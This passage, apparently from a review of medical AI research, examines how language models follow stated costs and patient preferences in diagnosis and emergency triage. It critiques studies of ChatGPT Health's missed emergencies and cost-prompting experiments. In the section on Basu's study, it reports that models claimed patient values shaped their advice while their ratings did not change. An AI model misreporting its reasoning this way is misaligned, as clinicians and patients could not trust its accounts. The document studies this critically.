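If the model fully adopts the costs it is given, the predicted gain is 36 percent. If it only moves to a ratio of 4, the predicted gain based on the costs it adopts is 28 percent, and the actual gain should be close to that. The example also shows that progress scores are a poor guide to harm. Moving halfway brings more than three quarters of the benefit here, and neither the overshoot nor the move in the wrong direction affects any patient, because nobody's probability lies between the old and new thresholds. With other patients, either move could cause harm.

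In the real data, the actual gain correlated with the predicted gain from full adoption at r = 0.56 and with the predicted gain from the adopted costs at r = 0.91. Squaring these correlations, the predictions account for about 31 percent and 83 percent of the variation in actual gains, respectively.

The researchers conclude that the shortfall comes mainly from models adopting the wrong costs, rather than from behaviour that no set of costs can describe. This is encouraging because a better prompt might correct a predictable error, whereas random decisions would be hard to fix that way. For example, if a model always moved halfway from 2 to the requested ratio on a logarithmic scale, a user who wanted a ratio of 8 could ask for 32. But the models in this experiment were too inconsistent for users to rely on such a correction without testing it for each model and disease.

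Only the correlation of 0.56 tests a forecast made from information available before anyone ran the cost prompt. The correlation of 0.91 relies on the adopted costs, which the researchers calculate from the model's decisions after the prompt, and those same decisions determine the actual gain. It shows that three fitted costs, together with the plain probabilities, summarize the new decisions well enough to reproduce their losses.

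"Adopted costs" also covers anything that changes decisions as a change of costs would. The fitted costs will be wrong if a model will not call a 20 percent chance likely, if it takes the formula for total loss literally, or if its probabilities shift. The result therefore shows that the error is systematic, but not which step in the model's reasoning produces it.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a gain. If every model achieved half of the gain that full adoption predicts, the correlation would still be 1. Differences in how models behave at the start can also raise the correlation. A model that defers on every patient has a lot to gain when the requested deferral cost is high, and it gets much of that gain as soon as it starts answering, even if it doesn't use the numbers.

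The researchers could check for this by scoring the decisions they already have from each cost prompt under every set of costs, not just the set in that prompt. If a model follows the numbers, its decisions from the 8:1 prompt should score better under 8:1 costs than its decisions from the 2:1 prompt. If both score equally well, the model has reacted to the presence of costs and not to their size.

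The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence too. The researchers calculate a p-value of about four in a billion for the correlation of 0.56 by treating the 96 settings as independent. But the six settings for each model-domain pair share the same patients, elicited probabilities and baseline decisions. With only 16 independent points, a correlation of 0.56 would still be fairly strong evidence, but much weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

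### Side effects of supplying a probability

A probability prompt leaves out costs and adds a sentence with the other input to the decision, an estimated probability of illness. The sentence doesn't name a source for the estimate, which is the reference probability in one version and the model's own elicited probability in the other.

Both versions gave much higher consistency scores than the cost prompts. As before, the scores compare decisions with the costs recovered under the same prompt. The calculation uses the probability shown to the model.

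| Model | Reference probability supplied | Own estimate supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 89.8% | 86.9% |

Yamin and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning models, GPT-5 High and DeepSeek-R1, use structured information well. The task is also much easier, since a model that sees the probability only has to compare it with a cut-off. A model that answered "yes" above 50 percent and "no" below would score 100 percent, because its answers would fit equal error costs and a high deferral cost. The question, whether the patient is likely to have the condition, suggests that rule. High consistency under these prompts therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing the harm of a missed illness.

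Models deferred less and their recovered deferral costs rose when the prompt included either number. The researchers attribute the change to stating the uncertainty explicitly. But the model can decide in the sample answer in both probability prompts, whereas it can't in the baseline prompt's sample. A test with identical sample answers would show how much of the change comes from the probability.

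To test whether the model's costs stayed fixed, the researchers repeated the prediction for the prompt that gave the reference probability. They first replaced the model's own probabilities with the reference ones and kept its baseline costs. If the prompt had changed only what the model believed about the patient, the predicted and actual gains should have agreed, but they were weakly negatively correlated (r = −0.26). When the researchers also replaced the baseline costs with those recovered after the probability prompt, the correlation was 0.75.

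Constant deferral can explain why the prediction fails. Suppose a model acts on costs of 1 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.04 for a deferral. It defers whenever the chance of illness is between 4 and 96 percent, which covers all 100 patients in the invented group. Correcting its probabilities changes none of those decisions as long as the corrected values stay within that range, so the predicted gain is zero. Now suppose supplying the probability makes the model stop deferring and answer "yes" above 50 percent and "no" below. It then misses 10 illnesses and raises 8 false alarms.

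Whether this is an improvement depends on the costs used to score it. With costs of 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.8 for a deferral, deferring on everyone gives a loss of 80, and the definite answers give a loss of 58, which is 28 percent lower. If the cost of a deferral is 0.2 instead, deferring on everyone gives a loss of 20, and the same answers nearly triple it. The prediction is zero in both cases because it leaves out the change in deferral, which accounts for the whole effect.

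The negative sign deserves little weight. The reported p-value is 0.01, but the probability prompt contains no costs, so each model makes only one set of decisions per domain. The researchers score that same set under all the sets of costs. If the repeated scores added no independent information, there would be only 16 points, and a correlation of −0.26 would have a p-value of about 0.33. The correlation of 0.75 would still be convincing with 16 points, although both it and the 0.91 for cost prompts depend on costs fitted after the prompt.

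This experiment didn't include a prompt with both a probability and a set of costs, so it can't show whether explicit costs would prevent the drop in deferral. A hospital might add a well-tested risk score to its prompt to make the model's estimates more accurate. On this evidence, the score could also make the model send fewer uncertain patients for further tests, so the hospital should compare deferral rates with and without it.

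## Telling a model which costs to use in emergency triage

Yamin and colleagues found that models followed stated costs more closely in emergency triage, where the only decision is whether to send a patient to the emergency department, than in diagnosis. They reused the patients from a study in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health had missed half of the clear emergencies. They argue that a prompt can set a model's cost ratio in triage, and that ChatGPT Health missed so many emergencies largely because nobody had told it how to weigh them. The evidence for the first claim is considerably stronger than the evidence for the second.

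### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it from 9 to 11 January with 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. Each prompt described a patient in the first person and asked for an explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters:

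- A, monitor at home,
- B, see a doctor in the next few weeks,
- C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours,
- D, go to the emergency room now.

The prompt told the service to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

The 60 descriptions covered 30 scenarios, each written once with test results and measurements and once without. The researchers ran every description in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, an obstacle to getting care, and an "anchoring" remark that might falsely reassure or alarm, for a total of 960 answers. Three physicians had set the correct level for each case, or two neighbouring levels where both were reasonable. D was the only correct level for 64 of the 960 answers, and ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level in 33 of those (51.6 percent).

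The 64 emergencies come from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario has two descriptions, each with 16 versions. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent all of those patients to the emergency room.

| Scenario | Physicians' level | Sent to the emergency room |
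|---|---|---|
| Four textbook emergencies | D | 128 of 128 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | D | 27 of 32 |
| Asthma attack | D | 4 of 32 |
| Bell's palsy (facial weakness) | C | 22 of 32 |

The service missed 52 percent of clear emergencies, or 17 percent if the textbook emergencies are included. Asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One reviewer objected that two conditions were too few, and that the count of 960 answers made the test seem larger than it was because most of the variations hardly changed the outcome. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the sample of emergencies was small, but replied that the failures were clear and could harm patients.

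The service also made at least 50 emergency room referrals for patients without an emergency, according to the study's supplement, although *Healthcare Brew (2026)* reported that it made none. Nearly all were for patients who needed to see a doctor within a day or two, or for whom that was one of two acceptable answers. The row for Bell's palsy is calculated from the supplement's results by medical field, where that scenario is the only clear case under ear, nose, throat and neurology.

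ChatGPT Health often described the danger correctly in the cases it got wrong. It told one patient that the results fitted early or mild ketoacidosis, a condition that always needs emergency care, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It noted that the asthma patient could speak in full sentences, and treated this as a reason to wait. Answers like these could come from a model that identifies the danger but sets its threshold for emergency referral too high, or equally from one that lacks information about how quickly these conditions get worse.

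### The dispute over the answer format

Brianna Bower, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Healthcare Brew that the study was misleading because it did not reflect how people usually discuss health with ChatGPT. One of the journal's reviewers had also objected to forcing the model to choose a letter and suggested letting it answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used a single prompt template and had not tested other wordings, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real consumers give less complete information than a clinician's description contains, so the model was unlikely to perform better in real use.

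Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera dispute that argument in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). Patients misreport symptoms as well as leaving them out, but in a real conversation the model can also ask questions, so nobody can tell from a single message whether real use would be safer or more dangerous. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy rose from 63.6 percent with the exam-style prompt to 70.1 percent when the messages were written as a patient might write them and no format was required.

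The effect was much larger in a test of the asthma scenario that changed only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

But removing the format made the advice less urgent on the prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues had actually used. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took one version of the asthma prompt and one of the ketoacidosis prompt, both without measurements. They gave the five models each original prompt once and two stripped-down versions of it twice each. The table counts the answers that both judges, which were also language models, classified as recommending emergency care.

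| Prompt | Asthma | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Patient's question without the answer format | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Patient's description only | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

For three more ketoacidosis answers, one judge chose emergency care and the other chose care at home. One judge may have read the scale backwards, because this study uses A for an emergency and the original uses D. Counting all three as emergencies would not change the direction of the result. The numbers are small, but they conflict with the paper's title. The paper's claim that models triaged ketoacidosis correctly in every trial also holds only for its own scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for only 9 of the 16 original ketoacidosis prompts: all 8 without an anchoring remark and 1 of the 8 with one.

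*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It examined the internal activity of three small open models. A simple classifier could identify emergencies from the models' representation of the case, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. This information was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. Multiple choice helped or hurt depending on the model, and when a case got different answers in the two formats, they usually differed by only one triage level.

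So the 52 percent rate comes from one service, one question format and mainly one patient. The dispute over question format also affects the reanalysis by Yamin and colleagues, because they replaced the choice among four letters with another forced choice.

### A yes-or-no question with stated costs

Yamin and colleagues kept the patients' descriptions but asked only whether the patient should be admitted to the emergency room now. In a separate query, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, which makes 18 configurations:

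- GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI,
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic,
- DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash.

The cost prompt adds the costs of a missed emergency and an unnecessary visit, describes the model as trained in decision analysis, and instructs it to minimize the expected cost given the probabilities. The researchers used seven cost ratios. The threshold formula gives the following cut-offs.

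| Missed emergency : unnecessary visit | Refer when the probability is at least |
|---|---|
| 1:100 | 99.0% |
| 1:10 | 90.9% |
| 1:5 | 83.3% |
| 1:1 | 50.0% |
| 5:1 | 16.7% |
| 10:1 | 9.1% |
| 100:1 | 1.0% |

The paper's methods section describes these instructions as ordinary language, like what a clinic might give its staff, not as a formula. However, the template in the appendix lists the numbers as costs and includes an instruction to minimize expected cost, so the results apply to fairly technical instructions.

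The main analysis covers 576 case variants, 64 of them emergencies. It leaves out 384 variants for which the physicians accepted either an emergency visit or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A second analysis adds those 384 variants and another 288, which Yamin and colleagues call textbook cases, for a total of 1,248, and counts 640 as emergencies. Only 128 of the 288 are the textbook emergencies in the table of results above. The other 160 describe people with suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues had added these variants to test whether the service displayed a crisis helpline.

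In this second analysis, advice to see a doctor the next day counts as an error for 448 patients for whom the physicians had accepted it. ChatGPT Health's sensitivity falls to about 42 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 8 percent. The figure's caption attributes these numbers to GPT-5-mini, but they appear to come from ChatGPT Health's published decisions, since 50 false alarms among the 608 non-emergencies would also give 8 percent. By that count it missed around 370 emergencies, only 33 of them clear ones. The original study had rated its answers acceptable for 99.5 percent of the 384 borderline variants.

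For recovering the models' costs, which doesn't depend on the physicians' labels, Yamin and colleagues use the larger set.

### What the models did when nobody stated the costs

In the paper's main figure, four models with high reasoning have areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 0.99, so they nearly always gave a patient with an emergency a higher probability than a patient without one. On the larger set, where many emergencies are borderline, the areas are 0.88 to 0.94.

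The high figures rest on few patients. The 576 cases are 32 variants each of only 18 scenarios, two of which are emergencies. Pairing each emergency scenario with each of the 16 others gives 32 pairs, and getting one pair completely wrong lowers the area by about 0.03. The whole range from 0.95 to 0.99 is little more than one such mistake. The results show that the models can tell asthma attacks and ketoacidosis from complaints such as a sore throat or an elevated liver test, but not that they can recognize emergencies in general. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling individual cases, which treats the 32 near-copies of a scenario as separate patients and makes the results look more precise than they are.

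The models' defaults differed much more than their rankings did. ChatGPT Health found 48 percent of the emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients to the emergency department. When given no costs, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 found 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies and sent 12 to 28 percent of the other patients. These three models each missed at most 4 emergencies and raised roughly 60 to 140 false alarms, while ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and raised about 50 false alarms. Even compared with the model that raised the most false alarms, ChatGPT Health avoided only about three false alarms for each additional emergency it missed. Anyone who considers a missed emergency more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would therefore prefer any of the three models on these cases.

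In all 18 configurations, the recovered default ratios gave moderate to strong weight to missed emergencies. The ratios varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that raises the reasoning level to get better answers may therefore unintentionally change how many patients the system sends in.

Other studies also find that chatbots have different defaults. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots that missed fewer psychiatric emergencies also tended to recommend overly urgent care more often. One would expect this if they ranked patients about equally well but used different thresholds. The same paper reports that OpenEvidence, another medical AI service, missed 12.5 percent of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health cases. It missed 25 percent when the description contained only symptoms and none when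 it included measurements. ChatGPT Health had done slightly worse with measurements than without.

Thresholds don't explain every difference between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11 of 50. If ChatGPT-5.5 had only been using a more cautious threshold, it should also have recommended overly urgent care more often than Grok. Over all 150 answers, it did so 8 times and Grok 11 times. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows no sign of a trade-off, so ChatGPT-5.5 probably judged the cases better.

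A benchmark can also apply different costs without telling the models about them. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which tests triage in Nigerian primary care, scores answers under three sets of costs. One penalizes missed emergencies heavily, another penalizes unnecessary referrals to hospitals that are nearly full, and the third is a compromise between them. Every model gets the same prompt, so the scores show how well each model's default decisions suit each health system, but not whether a model would change its decisions if told which system it was working in.

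### How closely the models followed the stated costs

Yamin and colleagues measured adoption by inferring a cost ratio from each configuration's decisions under each prompt and comparing it with the ratio they had requested.

| Configuration | Response to the requested ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all reasoning levels | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
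| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek without reasoning | Barely moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, all levels | Moved the right way, but too little |

The configurations that barely changed kept a high cost ratio whatever ratio the prompt specified. A model with a fixed ratio of 8:1 would seem to follow instructions fairly well if a user asked for 5:1 or 10:1, and the user would discover the problem only by asking for 1:1 or 1:10. Since all the defaults already favoured safety, asking a model to put more weight on missed emergencies is a weak test of whether it follows instructions. Asking for fewer referrals is more informative, even though few hospitals would want to do so.

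The Claude models' recovered ratios covered a narrower range than the requested ones, and fell short most clearly at the extremes. The paper plots the ratios without listing them, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If a user asks for 100:1 and the model acts on 20:1, the referral threshold is 4.8 percent instead of 1 percent, which matters only for patients with a very low risk. If the user asks for 1:10 and the model acts on 1:3, the threshold is 75 percent instead of 91 percent, and the model will refer every patient whose risk falls between those values, against the user's wishes.

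The extreme ratios are also the hardest to recover. Ratios of 10:1 and 100:1 lead to different decisions only for patients whose stated probability is between 1 and 9 percent. If a model seldom gives probabilities that low, its decisions under the two prompts will look alike even if it follows both correctly. Weaker configurations gave probabilities in a narrow range, so their ratios are especially uncertain.

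Another type of prompt gave the model a probability threshold instead of the costs. For a cost ratio of 10:1, it told the model to judge the probability first and refer the patient if that probability was at least 0.09. The results were similar. Most configurations with reasoning stayed close to the threshold they were given, while those without reasoning mostly kept a low threshold even when given a high one.

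The threshold prompt converts the cost ratio into a risk threshold for the model, so a model that could not turn 10:1 into 9 percent should have improved. The configurations without reasoning did not, so their difficulty must lie in estimating the risk or in comparing it with the threshold. Both prompts require a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", so a model without reasoning cannot work out a probability in writing before it answers. GPT-5.4 still succeeded without reasoning, so a capable enough model doesn't need that step.

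For most configurations, between 80 and 100 percent of decisions matched the best action under the recovered ratio. These consistency scores are higher than those for diagnosis, but they are also easier to achieve, because with only two actions, choosing at random would match half the decisions on average.

### Whether unstated priorities explain the missed emergencies

Yamin and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health's under-triage came much more from an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals than from an inability to recognize emergencies. The probabilities given by GPT-5-mini, the model on which the service reportedly ran, ranked the patients well, and ChatGPT Health operated near the end of the curve where both referrals and false alarms are rare. When they asked GPT-5-mini to use a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50 percent, with no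 increase in unnecessary referrals.

Sensitivity can rise this much without more false alarms, although a lower threshold usually brings more, if the ROC curve is almost vertical in places. With so few scenarios, it may well be. Half of the 64 emergencies involve the same asthma patient, so a small drop in the threshold could add up to 32 correct referrals at once. If ChatGPT Health had referred the asthma patient every time and changed nothing else, its sensitivity would have risen from 48 to 92 percent.

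Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. No single cost ratio can close that gap. They suggest that the service's decisions may not reflect one consistent set of priorities. The gap is much smaller on the larger set of cases.

ChatGPT Health sent 22 of 32 patients with facial weakness from Bell's palsy to the emergency room, but only 4 of 32 with an asthma attack. If it applied one threshold to everyone, it must have rated most of the patients with facial weakness as more likely to need emergency care than most of the patients with asthma. By the physicians' standard, that would be a mistake about risk. Alternatively, it may have used a lower threshold for facial weakness, which can be a sign of stroke. A clinician might reasonably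 do the same, but then its priorities would differ by condition, and it would have no general preference against referral.

When the prompt didn't mention costs, the recovered defaults for all 18 configurations, including the three for GPT-5-mini, gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary visits. ChatGPT Health's prompt didn't mention costs either. If its underlying model has the same default, the lack of instructions can't by itself explain why the service seemed to give more weight to unnecessary visits.

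A model can lean towards safety and still miss emergencies if its probabilities are too low. Suppose a model refers patients from 17 percent upward, which corresponds to 5:1, but gives the asthma patient a probability of only 12 percent. It will then recommend staying home or seeing a doctor the next day. On the ROC curve, it will look like a model that gives too much weight to avoiding unnecessary visits, although its only error is the low probability. Asking for 10:1 lowers the threshold to 9 percent and produces the right referral, even though the model's priorities were not the problem. This is a realistic possibility, because Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

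Probability is also harder to separate from preference in triage than in diagnosis. Whether a patient has ketoacidosis is a matter of fact, but whether they need emergency care also depends on how much harm a delay could do and how much risk is acceptable. When a model gives a 30 percent probability that a patient needs emergency care, the uncertainty may be entirely about whether a mild case justifies a visit tonight, not about the diagnosis. The probability then already includes a judgment about harms, and applying a stated cost ratio counts those harms twice. The classic threshold model of treatment has the same weakness when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent.

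The four lettered answers could also explain some of the difference. Answer C gave ChatGPT Health the moderate option of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the yes-or-no question doesn't mention. A model that won't answer "no" for an asthma attack might still choose C. Nobody has published a direct test of this on ChatGPT Health, but the free-text experiment shows that the form of the answer can reverse a model's advice for asthma.

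Yamin and colleagues also could not test the service itself, because the January version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. The model was identified as GPT-5-mini from the log kept by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Of the configurations tested, GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning agreed most often with the service's published decisions, which supports the identification but does not prove it. Yamin and colleagues say they did not set out to audit the product.

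In the experiment, stating a cost ratio made GPT-5-mini refer more of these patients, so a similar instruction might well have helped ChatGPT Health. Even if it had, that would not show that a wrong preference caused its errors.

### Why the triage results look better than the diagnosis results

In the diagnosis experiment, the same kind of instruction moved models by uneven amounts and sometimes in the wrong direction. The two experiments differ in several ways.

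| | Diagnosis | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude 5 models, DeepSeek V4 |
| Actions | Diagnose, rule out or defer | Refer or don't refer |
| Meaning of "yes" | The patient is likely to have the condition | The patient should go to the emergency department |
| Instruction | Consider the listed costs | Minimize the expected cost |
| Cases | Heart disease, diabetes, fever, infant crying | 39 triage scenarios in many versions |

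Most of the triage models are newer than the diagnosis models, and newer models generally follow complicated instructions better. But GPT-5-mini with reasoning followed the requested ratio closely in triage, while GPT-5 with high reasoning, a larger model from the same family and the best of the diagnosis models, was much less reliable in diagnosis. Progress between generations is a poor explanation for that gap. It suggests that the task, the prompt or the way of measuring made a considerable difference, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

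Triage has only two actions, which simplifies both the task and the analysis. A model has to apply one threshold instead of two, and it can't defer. In diagnosis, several models deferred on almost every patient, which left too few definite answers to recover the ratio of the two error costs. In triage, every answer is definite and helps to locate the threshold. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better measurement rather than from a change in the models' behaviour.

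The triage prompt is also clearer because, unlike the diagnosis prompt, it tells the model what to do with the numbers. It also asks about an action, so a model can refer a patient with a 20 percent chance of an emergency without calling an emergency likely. If the wording made the difference, hospitals would benefit, because they can copy a prompt much more easily than replace a model.

The wide range of cost ratios in the triage experiment makes errors look small on the paper's graph. The ratios run from 1:100 to 100:1, a factor of 10,000, so a model that acts on twice the requested ratio is off by less than 8 percent of the logarithmic axis. In the diagnosis experiment's progress scores, an error of the same size can look like complete failure, because a model that should move from 4:1 to 8:1 but acts on half the requested ratio is still at 4:1.

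No published experiment separates these causes, but one would not be hard to design. Researchers could give GPT-5-mini the heart disease cases under each prompt, with and without the option to defer. If the triage prompt improved the results in both conditions, the wording would be responsible. If removing deferral helped regardless of the prompt, the number of actions would matter more. Researchers could also run DeepSeek-R1 on the triage cases to see how much depends on the generation of the model. Yamin and colleagues have released their triage code and every probability and decision, which other groups can use as a starting point.

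## Stating preferences in words instead of numbers

Patients and clinicians seldom state cost ratios. A patient might instead say "I would rather avoid surgery", or a hospital might tell a model to act as a cautious emergency physician. Such wording usually shifts models' answers in the intended direction, but it is hard to tell whether the shift is the right size, because the words don't specify one.

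Take the earlier invented example in which treatment leaves an ill patient 50 points better off and a well patient 5 points worse off, so the threshold for treating is 5/55, or 9 percent. Suppose the treatment is an operation, and the patient dreads it enough to count it as a loss of s points whether or not it proves necessary. The benefit falls to 50 − s, the harm rises to 5 + s, and the threshold becomes

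(5 + s) / 55.

If s is 5, the threshold is 18 percent, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 4.5:1. If s is 20, the threshold is 45 percent and the ratio is 1.2:1. A patient with a 30 percent chance of illness should have the operation if s is 5 and decline it if s is 20, but in either case could truthfully say that they would rather avoid surgery.

When a prompt states a cost ratio, as in the triage experiment, researchers can compare the model's recovered ratio with the requested one. When the prompt states the preference in words, they can score only the direction and size of the change. If one model raises its threshold from 9 to 10 percent and another raises it from 9 to 90 percent, both have moved in the right direction, but researchers can't tell which is closer to what the prompt requested.

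### Thirteen versions of two patients

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured how four models changed their advice when a patient stated a preference. The cases came from 98,759 notes on patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Software picked out 69 notes in which preferences seemed to matter and turned them into 22 case descriptions. The main experiment used two of these, one about a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care doctor and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

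Each description ended either with a statement from the patient or with a note that the patient had stated no preference. The twelve statements covered six topics, with two opposite statements on each. For four topics, Basu specified in advance how the statement should change the treatment.

| Topic | Should make treatment more aggressive | Should make treatment less aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Length and quality of life | Wants to live as long as possible, despite side effects | Puts quality of life first |
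| Risk | Accepts higher risks for a better outcome | Prefers the safest option |
| Cost | Cost is no concern | Needs a cost-effective option |
| Natural treatment | Prefers conventional medicine | Wants natural approaches first |

The other two topics were how much the patient wanted to take part in the decision and how complex a treatment plan they could manage. Basu expected these to affect the number of options or the complexity of the plan, so he set no direction for them.

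With 13 conditions, two patients and four models, the experiment had 104 trials, one for each combination. The models gave a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness and its risk from 1 to 5. Basu calculated four measures:

- The default value orientation is the average rating when the patient states no preference.
- The value sensitivity index is the size of the change in aggressiveness from that default, in either direction, divided by 4, the largest possible change.
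- The directional concordance rate is the share of the eight statements in the table above for which the rating moved the expected way.
- The value acknowledgment rate is the share of answers to a stated preference in which the model reported that it had acknowledged the preference.

| Model | Default aggressiveness | Default risk | Sensitivity | Average change in points | Moved as expected | Acknowledged |
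|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.177 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

The statements had sensible effects on average. In Basu's regression, a wish to live as long as possible raised the aggressiveness rating by about 1.4 points compared with no stated preference, and a willingness to take risks raised it by 1.3. A wish for the safest option lowered it by 1.1, while a need for a cheaper option lowered it by only a quarter of a point.

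The differences between models are much less certain. Each model gave only one answer per patient for each statement, so one changed rating can decide whether a statement counts as a success. Gemini scored lower for direction because of one statement out of eight.

The default also limits how far a rating can move. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so their ratings could fall by only one point but rise by three. Four of their five failures came on statements that should have made treatment less aggressive, and in all five the rating did not change. If the default treatment already suited a patient who wanted gentle care, keeping the same rating was reasonable, but it counts as a failure under Basu's measure. DeepSeek started in the middle of the scale, which may partly explain why it scored best.

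Basu intended these measures for "Values In the Model" labels, which participants in the RAISE Symposium on healthcare AI had proposed as an equivalent of nutrition labels. He concludes that each medical field would need its own label, because GPT-5.2's default was 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient. But there was only one patient per field, so the difference could just as well come from the individual patients.

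### Whether models acted on what they acknowledged

The perfect acknowledgment scores show little, because the prompt told the models to integrate any stated values into their reasoning, and the answer form had a true-or-false field for whether they had acknowledged them. In a second field, on whether the values had influenced the recommendation, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini answered "true" every time, and DeepSeek did so in all but one of its readable answers.

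The ratings often didn't match those claims. In six of the 32 combinations of eight statements and four models, the rating didn't change for either patient, although the model reported both times that the patient's values had influenced its advice. In a seventh, GPT-5.2's rating must have moved in the wrong direction for at least one patient. Three of the six combinations with unchanged ratings concerned cost, and a model could respond properly to that concern by suggesting a cheaper drug that is just as aggressive.

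Basu describes this as a gap between acknowledging values and acting on them, and says the ratings moved by only 3 to 7 percent of the possible range. But his sensitivity index gives 13 to 27 percent, so he seems to have divided by four twice. Even the correct figures are modest, but that may be appropriate, because a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm should get similar advice whether or not they care about cost.

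Treating the rating as the action is also a problem, because the model rates its own recommendation. It could recommend a different treatment and give it the same rating, or raise the rating from 3 to 4 without changing the treatment. The experiment therefore compares one self-report with another. Basu acknowledges that clinicians haven't validated the ratings, and plans a larger study in which clinicians will judge the recommendations without knowing which condition each came from.

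He also tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2, using only the heart patient.

| Change to the prompt | Sensitivity | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment in a decision matrix | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change if the patient held the opposite values | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Show examples of how values should change advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
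| Have a second prompt check the advice against the values | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| Report the model's own default values first | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |

The two best changes gained one statement out of eight, and no change had a statistically significant effect on the ratings. The second prompt could not have helped, because Basu recorded its criticism without passing it back to the model. This accidentally repeated the original experiment, and two of the 13 ratings still changed, even though he had set the models to give the most repeatable answers possible. Listing the patient's values and explaining the opposite case also changed only two ratings each. The other three prompts changed five each, so they may have had some effect.

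### Earlier attempts with attributes and examples

Two years earlier, Hu, Ray and colleagues had tried to steer medical decisions without cost ratios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). They described a decision maker by six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for current patients, moral desert and utilitarianism. They wrote 62 triage scenarios whose answers showed a high or low level of an attribute. A risk-averse person, for instance, would accept a somewhat worse average outcome for a narrower range of outcomes. The prompt defined the attribute and described how someone with a high or low level of it behaves.

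Without instructions, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chose the answer matching the target level of an attribute about half the time. With instructions, it did so 80 percent of the time for high levels and 76 percent for low ones. The researchers then sampled several answers under the requested instruction and several under its opposite, and counted the first group as votes for an answer and the second as votes against it. This raised the scores to 83 and 86 percent, respectively. The instructions barely changed the answers of Falcon, a smaller model. Risk aversion, the attribute closest to the medical costs discussed so far, was one of the two that were harder for models to follow.

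Hu and colleagues designed the answers so that people could easily see which level each one showed. A high score therefore shows that a model understood the attribute and applied it to a clear choice, but not that it could apply a moderate amount of risk aversion to a close one.

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used example decisions instead of a description. The task was to decide which of two patients should see a doctor first. Kohane, a physician, made the choice for 200 pairs of simulated patients, and three models made the same choices before and after seeing another 100 pairs with a clinician's decisions. He proposed an Alignment Compliance Index (ACI) to measure the change:

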